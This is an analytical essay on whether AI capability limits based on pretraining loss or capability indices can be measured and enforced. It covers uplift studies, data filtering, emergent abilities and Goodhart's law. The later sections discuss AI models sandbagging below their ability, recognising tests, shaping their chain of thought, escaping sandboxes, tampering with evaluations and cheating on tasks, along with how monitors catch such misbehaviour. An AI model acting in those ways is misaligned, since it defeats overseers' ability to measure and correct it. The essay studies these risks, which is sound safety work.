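Two studies from early 2026 show how much the choice of proxy matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted novices did better than experts on most of the tests that both groups had taken. Models working alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices sometimes lowered the models' performance.

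*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to use either language models or only the internet. They had eight weeks to work through harmless tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from genetic material. About 5.2% of the language-model group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. These percentages represent about four and five people, too few to tell us much about a difference between the groups. The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. A statistical model that combined the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold uplift on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

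| Study | What participants did | Uplift | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 system card, 2025 | Wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | 2.5 | About 1.7 to 3.7, if the published spreads are standard deviations |
| *LLM Novice Uplift*, 2026 | Solved biology problems at a computer | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance*, 2026 | Carried out laboratory tasks | 1.4 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

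The studies used different people, models and tasks, so the ratios can't be compared precisely. But written tests probably greatly overstate how much mid-2025 models helped novices in the laboratory. Written advice doesn't give them steady hands or the judgment to recognise a contaminated culture.

This is the better kind of error for an upper bound. If a model can't help people even on paper, it probably can't help them much in a laboratory, so a developer can use the cheap test to clear weak models. But strong models now do well on paper, so the cheap test no longer clears them. The laboratory trial suggests that the models it studied gave limited help, but it doesn't rule out that they more than doubled success on a typical task. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are well behind the models anyone can use now.

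Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking proxies before relying on them. Researchers would describe tasks along several dimensions and calculate how similar any two are. They would then test whether a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks that they had not used to develop it. They could extend its results to less similar and more dangerous tasks only if these predictions reached an $R^2$ above, say, 0.25.

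This would be a big improvement on relying on expert opinion alone, but an $R^2$ of 0.25 is a low threshold for a capability limit. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the proxy explains, and at 0.25 the typical error in predicting the other task is only 13% smaller than with no proxy at all. An $R^2$ of 0.75 would halve the error. The dangerous task is by design less similar to the proxy than the tasks in the check are, so the error in predicting it is probably larger.

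They also suggest forecasting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and keeping human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. That would save months for a minor update. But for a model better than any in the earlier trials, the forecast would extend the fitted relationship beyond its data, and accurate forecasts matter most for enforcing a limit on such models.

### Limits created by removing knowledge

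A developer can also try to keep a model below a capability limit by leaving dangerous material out of its training. Moonshot AI published an unusually clear test of this in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. Moonshot found that the extra training was also making the model better at hacking. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot attributed this skill to security material in a general dataset used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

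It then tested both versions internally on exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the target run code that the model chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives other models' scores.

| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
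| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The score rose by 48 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. It would have risen by 57 without the removal, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the gain. Writing an exploit depends heavily on general skill at reading code, finding errors and trying again, and Moonshot deliberately kept training those skills. Maier rightly points out that 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download. K3 and K3.1 Pro share a base model, so a limit on pretraining loss would not have distinguished between them, despite the 48-point difference in their scores.

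The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing open weights that extend the frontier of cyber capability, which is a weaker goal than making the model incapable of hacking. On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro scored above DeepSeek's open model before the removal and below it afterward. Maier adds that Moonshot also compared K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months. Such a rule restricts how soon an ability spreads, because the permitted score rises whenever another company releases a better model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that another Chinese company, Z.ai, instead held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

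Filtering seems to work better for specialised facts than for skills. In the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, with no noticeable loss in other areas. But they could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, so a search tool could supply some of what the filter removed. An assessor who tests a filtered model without tools will therefore overstate the benefit of filtering.

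More precise filters may have larger effects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens about medicine, their stand-in for a dangerous subject, from the training data. At their largest scale, this made training about 7,000 times less efficient at teaching the model medicine. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but their models were far smaller than frontier ones. A developer using this method would also have to identify the dangerous material in advance and find nearly all of it.

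### Putting the knowledge back

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the equipment can train it further, so a limit on an open model has to cover what it can do after retraining. The template's provision for new kinds of attack fails for open models because the developer can't watch how people use the model or withdraw it.

Methods that try to erase knowledge after training offer little protection. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several in their 2024 paper *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They fine-tuned the treated models on some of the supposedly erased facts, then tested them on the rest. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the knowledge was still there.

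Leaving the material out of pretraining is more durable because the model has to learn it from scratch. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with other protections. But training one of these models on 300 million tokens takes only about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations by the $6ND$ formula, or about nine hours on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed. The experiment shows that an attacker would need at least that much computation, but it doesn't rule out success with ten or a hundred times as much, which many attackers could pay for if the model is small. Collecting 300 million tokens of suitable text might be harder.

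Moonshot's 81% describes K3.1 Pro as released. For a capability limit, a more useful number would be how much retraining brings the score back to 90.5%. K3.1 Pro might need very little, since it already exploits most of the flaws and an attacker could train it on public reports of others. Before releasing the weights, a developer can measure this by retraining the filtered model on the removed material, testing it again, and comparing the new score, rather than the original, with the limit. OpenAI did something similar when it tried to maximise the dangerous abilities of its own open model before release.

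## Limits on broad or unforeseen capabilities

Once someone has decided which material is dangerous, a developer can retrain a filtered model on that material and test it again. Developers' safety frameworks also start from a list of named dangers. A limit on "general intelligence" or "anything dangerous" has no such list. To confirm that a model complies, an assessor would have to show that every ability the limit covers is below the permitted level, including abilities nobody has thought of.

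### Fifty chances to be wrong

Suppose assessors do have a list of 50 dangerous abilities, and for each one the evidence leaves a 1% chance that the model exceeds the limit without anyone noticing. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39.$$

Even when the evidence for each ability looks strong, there is therefore about a 40% chance that the model exceeds at least one limit. To reduce that chance to 5%, the assessors would have to cut the chance for each ability to about 0.1%.

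But the errors are often correlated. If the testers used a poor scaffold, they probably underestimated many abilities at once. The table gives the results for normally distributed errors with the same correlation between every pair.

| Correlation between errors | Chance that the model exceeds at least one limit | Average number exceeded when this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 2.9 |
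| 0.9 | 5% | 11 |
| 1 | 1% | 50 |

Correlation between abilities makes it less likely that any of them will exceed the limit, but if any do, more of them will on average. The expected number over the limit is one half in every row.

The relevant correlation is between the errors, and it can be much lower than the correlation between the abilities. Benchmark scores rise and fall together mainly because of general capability, which a capability index already measures. Each model's remaining strengths and weaknesses may be nearly independent, which would put an index limit closer to the 39% row. The errors of a loss limit are probably more correlated, because good reinforcement learning can raise many abilities at once without changing the loss. A single mistake about post-training could then put a model over many limits together.

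Abilities missing from the list cannot enter this calculation at all. Whatever the correlations,

$$P(\text{any crossing}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{50} p_i + P(\text{an unlisted ability crosses}).$$

Each $p_i$ comes from tests or expert judgment about a named ability. The last term has no such source, and an assessor who leaves it out treats it as zero. If there are 50 more independent abilities with the same 1% chance, the total rises from 39% to 63%. If there are 200 more instead, it rises to 92%. Testing the first 50 abilities cannot show which figure is closer.

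Developers have the same difficulty in measuring how models behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible environment, and that the company often writes a fixed test after finding a failure. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour, which could find failures that nobody had listed. A similar search for abilities would add to the list of known abilities, but it would not show how many remained undiscovered.

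### One skill far ahead of the average

A limit on average ability permits a model whose best ability is much stronger than its average. If a model's abilities vary independently around its average with a standard deviation of 5 index points, the best of 50 abilities will typically be about 11 points above the average, and the best of 500 about 15 points above. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a model whose average is just within the limit could be about a year ahead of it in its best ability. The limit therefore needs a margin that grows with the number of abilities, and nobody knows that number.

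OpenAI's recent models are a likely example. GPT-6.2 Astra has about the same loss as the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. Yet thezvi judged that Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one heavy user's impression rather than a test, but few people would guess from it that the model's mathematical ability was historic.

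Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found a similar gap under controlled conditions. While the loss was still above 2.2, their models improved steadily at answering questions about a passage of text. On MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, they still scored about 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. Both tests use multiple-choice exam questions, so the format does not explain the difference. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU is harder.

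Many individual skills do not improve reliably as the loss falls. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the others, scores jumped, fell, changed direction, or were too noisy to show a clear trend. The researchers acknowledge that better techniques might make more of the tasks predictable.

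They also found that the text used to measure loss can change which model looks stronger. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, models trained on two public datasets followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text. When they measured it on code instead, models trained on one of the datasets did much better on the test, even when their loss was higher. A limit based on loss on OpenAI's test text, which is also code, could mislead in the same way.

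### Abilities that appear suddenly

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports that their examples included multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Ganguli and colleagues warned the same year as Wei that dangerous abilities might appear in the same way.

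Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that accuracy can jump while the probability of the correct tokens improves smoothly. This can happen, for example, when a sum with a ten-digit answer earns credit only if every digit is right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
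|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model with 50% accuracy per digit would probably score zero on a test of 100 such sums, and a model with 70% would get about three right. Someone who looked only at the scores would think the ability appeared between 80% and 95%, although the models had been improving all along. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalizes this. If $Z_s$ is the underlying score of a model of size $s$ and $\tau$ is the pass mark, a pass-or-fail test measures $P(Z_s > \tau)$, which can rise sharply even when $Z_s$ changes gradually.

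Later work found that scoring explains only some of the jumps. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU by the probability that their models gave to the right answer, which can register small improvements, but the score stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, another continuous measure, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues point out that it can improve without the model getting better at the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, also points to sharp changes in models' internal representations during single training runs, which no choice of scoring method could produce.

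Chance in training can also determine whether an ability appears. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. It then tested them on longer sums than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the models split into two groups, one that did well and one that did poorly. Choosing different seeds could make performance appear to improve either smoothly or suddenly with model size. If frontier models behave like this too, a second training run with the same compute and data could produce an ability that the first did not, so testing the first model would not rule out that ability in the second.

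An exploit is useful only if every part works, so the useful ability may rise as steeply as the pass-or-fail score. This makes the dispute over scoring less important for a capability limit. Schaeffer's explanation does offer a practical remedy, which is to measure partial progress. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one such method, PassUntil, which estimates very small chances of success. Researchers can then predict a larger model's results from those of smaller models, but they have to choose the task first.

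The same restriction applies to the most direct attempt to predict a jump. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, started from models that were still guessing on a task. They described performance at a loss $L$ as

$$\text{performance} = B + A\max(E - L,\, 0),$$

where $B$ is the score from guessing, $A$ is how fast the score then improves, and $E$ is the loss at which the ability begins. Fine-tuning on examples of the task made the ability begin at a higher loss, in weaker models, and more examples moved the starting point further. By measuring this shift for different amounts of fine-tuning data and extrapolating back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, Snell and colleagues could estimate $E$ without a model that had reached it.

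The method came within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks where the answer was already known. In some cases it worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute as the ones it used. That gives useful but short notice. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers gain the equivalent of four times the compute in about nine months, even without larger training runs. The method also needs training examples of the task, so it cannot predict an ability that nobody has identified.

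PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* observes that developers often learn what a model can do only after building it. In early December 2026, after advances in cryptography, the US government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. thezvi took this as a warning that AI will gain abilities in ways people were not considering, and that anyone offering a fixed list of what AI will do starts from a bad premise. Many hacking tests measure whether a model can exploit flawed software, which is a different skill from finding weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption.

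### Permitted abilities that combine

Even a complete list of a model's abilities would leave out what the model can do by combining them. Fifty abilities form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Nobody can test them all, and testing each ability alone does not show which combinations matter.

There are documented examples of models and tools being more capable together than separately. A regulator might permit both a search engine and a model like the filtered ones in *Deep Ignorance*, but combining them restores some of what the filter removed. Similarly, a scaffold helped GPT-4 Turbo exploit buffer overflows, but could not have exploited any of them without a model.

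General proxies do not reliably capture gains from better scaffolds, tools and prompts. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted scores on software, hacking and AI research tasks from Chatbot Arena ratings, a measure of general quality. It made a low forecast for models with little optimisation and a high one for models with these improvements. The rating alone was not enough to determine what a finished system could do.

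Several agents can also complete a job that none of them could do alone. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and one agent gets each step right 80% of the time. It completes the whole job about 1% of the time. A second agent cannot do the steps, but it catches 90% of wrong results and sends the first agent back to try again. If it never rejects a correct result, the chance that an accepted step is right is

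$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1} \approx 0.976,$$

and the pair completes the job about 61% of the time. An assessor who tested each agent separately might have cleared both. The calculation assumes that the checker is equally good at catching all of the worker's mistakes. Two copies of the same model may share blind spots, which would reduce the gain.

Pretraining loss is the same whether a developer runs one copy of a model or ten thousand. A capability index can reflect what agents achieve together only if the tester ran them together. A limit on combined abilities therefore has to apply to the whole system, including its tools and the number of agents, and the developer has to test again when any of these changes.

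### Whether a general proxy covers the unforeseen

The main argument for general proxies is that they cover abilities nobody has thought of. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the best scientific basis for this argument. The researchers rely on earlier evidence that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence, and expect it to hold even for abilities that are hard to foresee.

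If the correspondence holds, a regulator can learn something about abilities it has not listed. Suppose people have used and closely studied a model with a loss of 0.90 for two years. A new model with the same loss and training data should have no abilities that the old one lacked, at least before post-training. The regulator can therefore draw on experience with the old model instead of testing for each ability on a list.

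This inference is valuable, but it applies only to losses that developers have already reached, and a limit on unforeseen abilities is most needed at losses that no model has reached. It also assumes fixed data, and frontier developers rarely keep their data fixed because better data is a major source of their progress.

Researchers have no general rule for predicting the loss at which a new ability will appear. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, four quite different tests of knowledge and mathematics all began to improve at about the same loss. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that models recalling a sequence of numbers from earlier in their input learned two things that look like parts of one skill at different losses. They learned to continue the sequence from the second number after the cue at a loss slightly above 0.1, but to predict the first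 number only at about 0.065. These levels were similar for models of different sizes, which supports using loss to compare models, but nobody could have predicted them from the loss alone.

Pachocki does not claim to know which abilities will come next, and Yudkowsky remarked that nobody predicted where the earlier ones would appear. Pachocki's history does allow a rough estimate of how often new abilities arrive. He names three advances since GPT-3.5, over a fall in loss of about 0.23. If advances arrive at random at that rate, there is about a 43% chance of at least one more as the loss falls from 0.73, OpenAI's best in November, to about 0.69, where he expects new abilities. With only three events to go on, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 80%, and counting the advances differently would change the estimate. The estimate also assumes a constant rate, whereas Pachocki expects larger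 leaps as the loss nears its floor.

Evaluators can therefore use a general proxy as a warning that a model needs a wider search for new abilities. They can also use it to rank models with similar data and post-training. When those differ, the ranking can be wrong, as it was when GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the more capable o3. The ranking is also less reliable for abilities that appear late. Du and colleagues found a rank correlation between loss and score of −0.996 for trivia questions but only −0.80 for MMLU, where many of the models were still guessing. A general proxy cannot show the reading at which a particular ability begins, and a regulator needs that reading to set a limit just above it.

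A regulator who wants to freeze AI capabilities at the current level does not need to know at what loss the next ability will appear. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a rule under which companies would train no model with a lower loss than current models for at least a few months. They think AI progress should slow down now, so they are not very concerned that loss corresponds to no particular task or that its lowest achievable value is unknown. Those problems affect the choice of when to stop, but a freeze only requires ranking models by capability, which loss does fairly well.

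But a freeze on loss would not stop new abilities from appearing. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build even smarter systems despite the cap. They still support the rule as an incomplete first step. The rule would probably delay some unforeseen abilities, but a model's compliance would not show that it has none.

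### Limits relative to people

Altman and Brockman want a limit relative to people because, according to OpenAI's statement, something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. They would let the limit rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. The statement does not specify which people to compare models with. A model could be far better at programming than the average adult, equal to the best specialist and worse than a team of fifty, so a limit of "twice human ability" would permit very different systems depending on the comparison group.

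The limit also has to specify how to treat uneven abilities. A rule against exceeding people at any one skill would ban even pocket calculators, since they are better than people at arithmetic. If the rule counts only average ability, a model could hack better than any human and still comply because a weak skill, such as reading diagrams, lowers its average.

METR's time horizon is probably the closest existing measurement, since it uses human working time as its scale. Lee reports horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. These figures measure the length of tasks the models can complete, but not how far the models surpass people. A competent programmer could do all the tasks, given enough time. A task that no person has completed has no human time to compare with.

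OpenAI's description of perplexity as its closest approximation of "model IQ" has a similar problem. Human IQ is a ranking, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On a normal curve, one person in eight billion would score about 195. Above that there is nobody to rank against, so a score of 300 has no clear meaning. Perplexity's scale continues past human level, but OpenAI's published losses include no human score. Getting one would require programmers to guess code one token at a time, which is a poor measure of programming skill.

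Direct contests could extend the scale somewhat. Under the Elo system used in chess, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

Under the Elo rating system, a player with a lead of 400 rating points is expected to score 91%, and one with a lead of 1,200 is expected to score 99.9%. A person playing an AI system with a 1,200-point lead would score about one point in a thousand games, so measuring the gap directly would take many thousands of games. Testers could instead compare people with a weak AI system, that system with a stronger one, and so on up to the most capable systems. But each comparison adds error, and the contests cover only tasks where someone can tell who won.

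The proposal to raise the limit as people become more capable creates another difficulty, because AI tools are one of the main ways in which people become more capable. Let $a$ be the ability of the best permitted AI system, and $h(a)$ the ability of a person who uses it. A relative limit might require

$$a \le k\,h(a),$$

where $k$ is how far above people society will let AI go. If people with the system always do at least as well as the system alone, then $h(a) \ge a$, and any $k$ of 1 or more permits every possible system. The limit restricts something only if the comparison is with people who have no AI, or with people whose tools stay fixed. Regulators would have to measure people under those conditions, and it will get harder to find experts who still work that way.

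A checkable version of a relative limit could measure whether people can still understand and control what a system does, which is what worries Altman and Brockman. Assessors could plant known faults in a model's work, such as a hidden weakness in a program or a false step in a proof, and count how many the reviewers find within a fixed time and with approved tools. A rule might require them to find 95%. The limit would then have a number, a reference group and a procedure, and it would rise as people got better at reviewing. This approach would also fit OpenAI's suggestion that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor models. Its weakness is that, if people design the faults, the test covers only the kinds of mistake or deception that people can think of, and a system well beyond human ability might produce others.

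## What happens to a measurement once it becomes a limit

Developers have always had an incentive to achieve low losses and high scores, and every curve that relates them to capability comes from models built under that incentive. A capability limit reverses it. A developer whose model is close to the limit benefits if the measurement makes the model look weaker than it is, or if the model gains abilities that don't affect the measurement.

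In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that proposed common limits, Pachocki writes that perplexity has stood the test of time, because many research teams have worked hard to improve it and doing so still delivers gains in general intelligence. This is good evidence that lowering perplexity makes models better. But all those teams were trying to lower it, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen if developers wanted to keep it high.

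The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem, now known as Goodhart's law, in 1975. As quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), the law is that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four forms of the law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

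### The four forms

The regressional form can occur without bad intent. When a proxy correlates imperfectly with capability, some models are stronger than their readings predict, and a developer choosing among compliant models will naturally pick one of those. In the earlier example, the limit was three standard deviations above the predicted score, so a single model had about a 0.1% chance of exceeding it. If the developer tries 100 training methods that all give the same reading and keeps the most capable model, that chance rises to about 13%, assuming the residuals are independent and normally distributed.

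*Embedded Agency* considers this the easiest form to counter, because a regulator can correct for the selection statistically. But the correction depends on how often extreme residuals occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model in which a measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the highest values of the measure go with lower values of the goal. Thick tails also matter for a limit. In the example, the 13% would become 50% if the residuals had the same standard deviation but followed a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

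In the extremal form, pressure moves systems outside the range where the relation held. A regulator might fit a curve to models whose developers used a tenth to a third of their training compute for reinforcement learning. Under a loss limit, a developer might use nine tenths for reinforcement learning, and the regulator would have to extrapolate the curve to the resulting model. This form is harder to anticipate because the old sample may contain no sign of the change.

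The causal form arises when a proxy and a goal are correlated partly because something else affects both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, rich companies with good researchers tend to run the largest training runs and find the best methods. Suppose that in past data, runs with ten times the compute scored 20 points higher, but the compute itself accounted for only 12 of those points. A regulator who cuts the permitted compute tenfold would then lower the score by 12 points, not the expected 20, because the company keeps its researchers.

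In the adversarial form, someone manipulates the measure on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example. A model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to some tokens in the test text, but could still be extremely capable. Anyone who checked would notice this trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect that subtler versions exist. A sufficiently capable model might also manipulate the measure by scoring below its ability.

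### The cost of distorting a reading

IT之家 reports that Kaplan cited Goodhart's law in warning that pretraining loss is the easier measure to manipulate. His warning is plausible because customers pay for a finished assistant or agent and never see its loss. A developer who can make the loss look worse without harming the finished model therefore loses no sales. A capability index measures the finished model, so a developer who wants a lower score has to either sell a worse product or report a score that misrepresents it.

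Loss depends on the training schedule, the training objective and the format of the test data, and developers have legitimate reasons to change all of these. Larsen and colleagues therefore think it may be unclear what counts as gaming. They ask how a rule should treat a company that trains its model to predict several tokens at once or uses an unusual tokenizer.

Changing the tokenizer alone can substantially change the reported loss, because loss is an average per token. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens and the total error stays the same, a loss of 0.68 becomes about 0.76. A model in the range where Pachocki expects new abilities would then appear no better than GPT-6.2. This can happen unintentionally. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head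 of AI, has suggested that companies might need to report loss per byte of text, which would remove this problem but not the others.

A developer that distorts the loss would still need an accurate figure, because its own researchers use loss to forecast how strong a model will be, and outside auditors might find that figure. Larsen and colleagues also consider a loss limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because loss is at least a concrete number. They expect people to notice the worst abuses and amend the standard.

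A developer can lower its score on the index without changing the product, by testing with a small token budget or a poor scaffold. The effect can be large: larger budgets added about 12 points on FrontierMath. Bad faith would be hard to prove because developers also limit budgets to save money.

Commercial pressure is also weaker for models that a company doesn't sell. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that the lowest point on Anthropic's curve is for its most capable internally deployed system, not a released product. A misleadingly low index score for such a system would not reduce sales. Yet companies can use internal models to build their successors, the process Kaplan most wants to keep under human oversight.

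### Displacement into reinforcement learning

Even if every developer reported its loss honestly, a loss limit would change how developers build models. A company that isn't allowed to lower its loss any further still has chips, researchers and competitors, so it will look for other ways to improve its models. According to Faisal, Kaplan worries that companies would turn to smaller pretrained models with heavier and potentially less safe post-training. Smaller models suit this approach because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many attempts at each problem. A model with a quarter of the parameters can make about four times as many attempts with the same compute.

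This is plausible because, even without a limit, OpenAI relied mainly on post-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It is harder to establish whether more reinforcement learning would make models less safe.

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, while reinforcement learning often rewards results. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues that rewarding imperfect measures such as user approval and benchmark scores produces cheating, overconfidence and flattery. If he is right, a limit meant to avoid one misleading measure could make developers rely more on others.

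Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed objective based on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. To specify a safe objective, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information. They contrast such objectives with ones that judge actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people.

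But the same theory gives some support to capability limits. It holds that the danger comes from competence, and that restricting capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe while still producing valuable results. A loss limit could therefore reduce the overall risk even if it led to more reinforcement learning, provided the resulting models were much less capable than they would have been without the limit.

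### The misalignment scores

Kaplan's evidence comes from automated misalignment tests in Anthropic's recent system cards. A lower score is better, and according to IT之家, the scores improve as the pretrained models get larger.

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The pattern fits Kaplan's argument but supports it only weakly, because the scores compare models of different sizes, whereas the argument is about giving a small model much more reinforcement learning. A better test would be to build two equally capable models, one from a large base model with light reinforcement learning and one from a small base model with much more, and compare their behaviour.

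Kaplan adds the caveat that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the result. A larger model might score better because it recognises the test and behaves better in response. OpenAI has found that the opposite bias can also occur. In one study, models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the ranking of Anthropic's four models may be more reliable than their scores.

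A separate benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan does not show the same improvement between Anthropic's two largest models. It measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks they could complete properly. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 4.1% for both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Models from several other companies had rates above 10%. With only 25 scenarios, the benchmark could easily miss a small difference between Opus and Fable. The much larger differences between companies suggest that how a developer designs its training matters a great deal, perhaps more than the size of the base model.

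### The case against lower loss

OpenAI has the opposite concern, because its models needed less written reasoning as their loss fell. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained. On this view, a small model with a lot of reinforcement learning has a safety advantage because it has to write out more of its thinking.

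Kaplan adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its chain of thought when asked to, so even written reasoning may become less trustworthy. But he thinks developers can still catch specific misbehaviour, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation, if they strengthen separate monitoring models along with the models they monitor.

The two companies worry about different parts of the same risk. Suppose a small, heavily trained model misbehaves on 3% of tasks and a monitor catches 90% of the cases. A model with lower loss misbehaves on only 1% of tasks, but the monitor catches 60% of the cases. The undetected rates are 0.3% and 0.4%, so the small model is slightly safer. If the monitor caught 80% of the second model's misbehaviour, its undetected rate would fall to 0.2% and it would be the safer model. Neither company has published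 the figures needed for this comparison between real models of equal capability.

### Unused methods

A loss limit can also cause unused pretraining methods to build up, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Researchers can keep finding better methods while the limit prevents their companies from using them in large runs. Someone could leak or steal these methods, and a company could use them all at once if the limit rose or the company decided to break it.

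OpenAI's loss has recently been falling at about 0.156 a year. If the underlying progress continued at that pace during a six-month freeze, about 0.08 of improvement would accumulate. The loss could then drop from 0.73 to 0.65 with the company's next model, skipping the whole range in which Pachocki expects new abilities and leaving no intermediate models to study. Relaxing the limit gradually would avoid this, provided companies followed it.

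If companies shift their work to reinforcement learning, the overhang is somewhat smaller, because they can use some of their progress during the freeze. Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit, because the time gained may outweigh the faster progress afterwards. They would favour it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

### Clustering below thresholds

If developers were avoiding a threshold, models would bunch just below it and be scarce just above it. There is little public evidence of this for AI. No law yet limits loss or index scores, so bunching could appear only at the compute thresholds, and developers seldom disclose their exact training compute.

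Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, the threshold at which California's duties begin. This does not establish that the company was avoiding those duties. Some of the models used far less compute, and the company gave no figures that would show a cluster near the threshold. It has also recommended lowering the threshold to $10^{25}$, which would make little sense if it were trying to escape the duties.

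Cost and limited hardware can also keep training runs small. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Epoch AI that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Continuing the earlier trend would have taken about $10^{27}$ FLOP and probably used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Meanwhile, researchers had found cheaper ways to improve performance.

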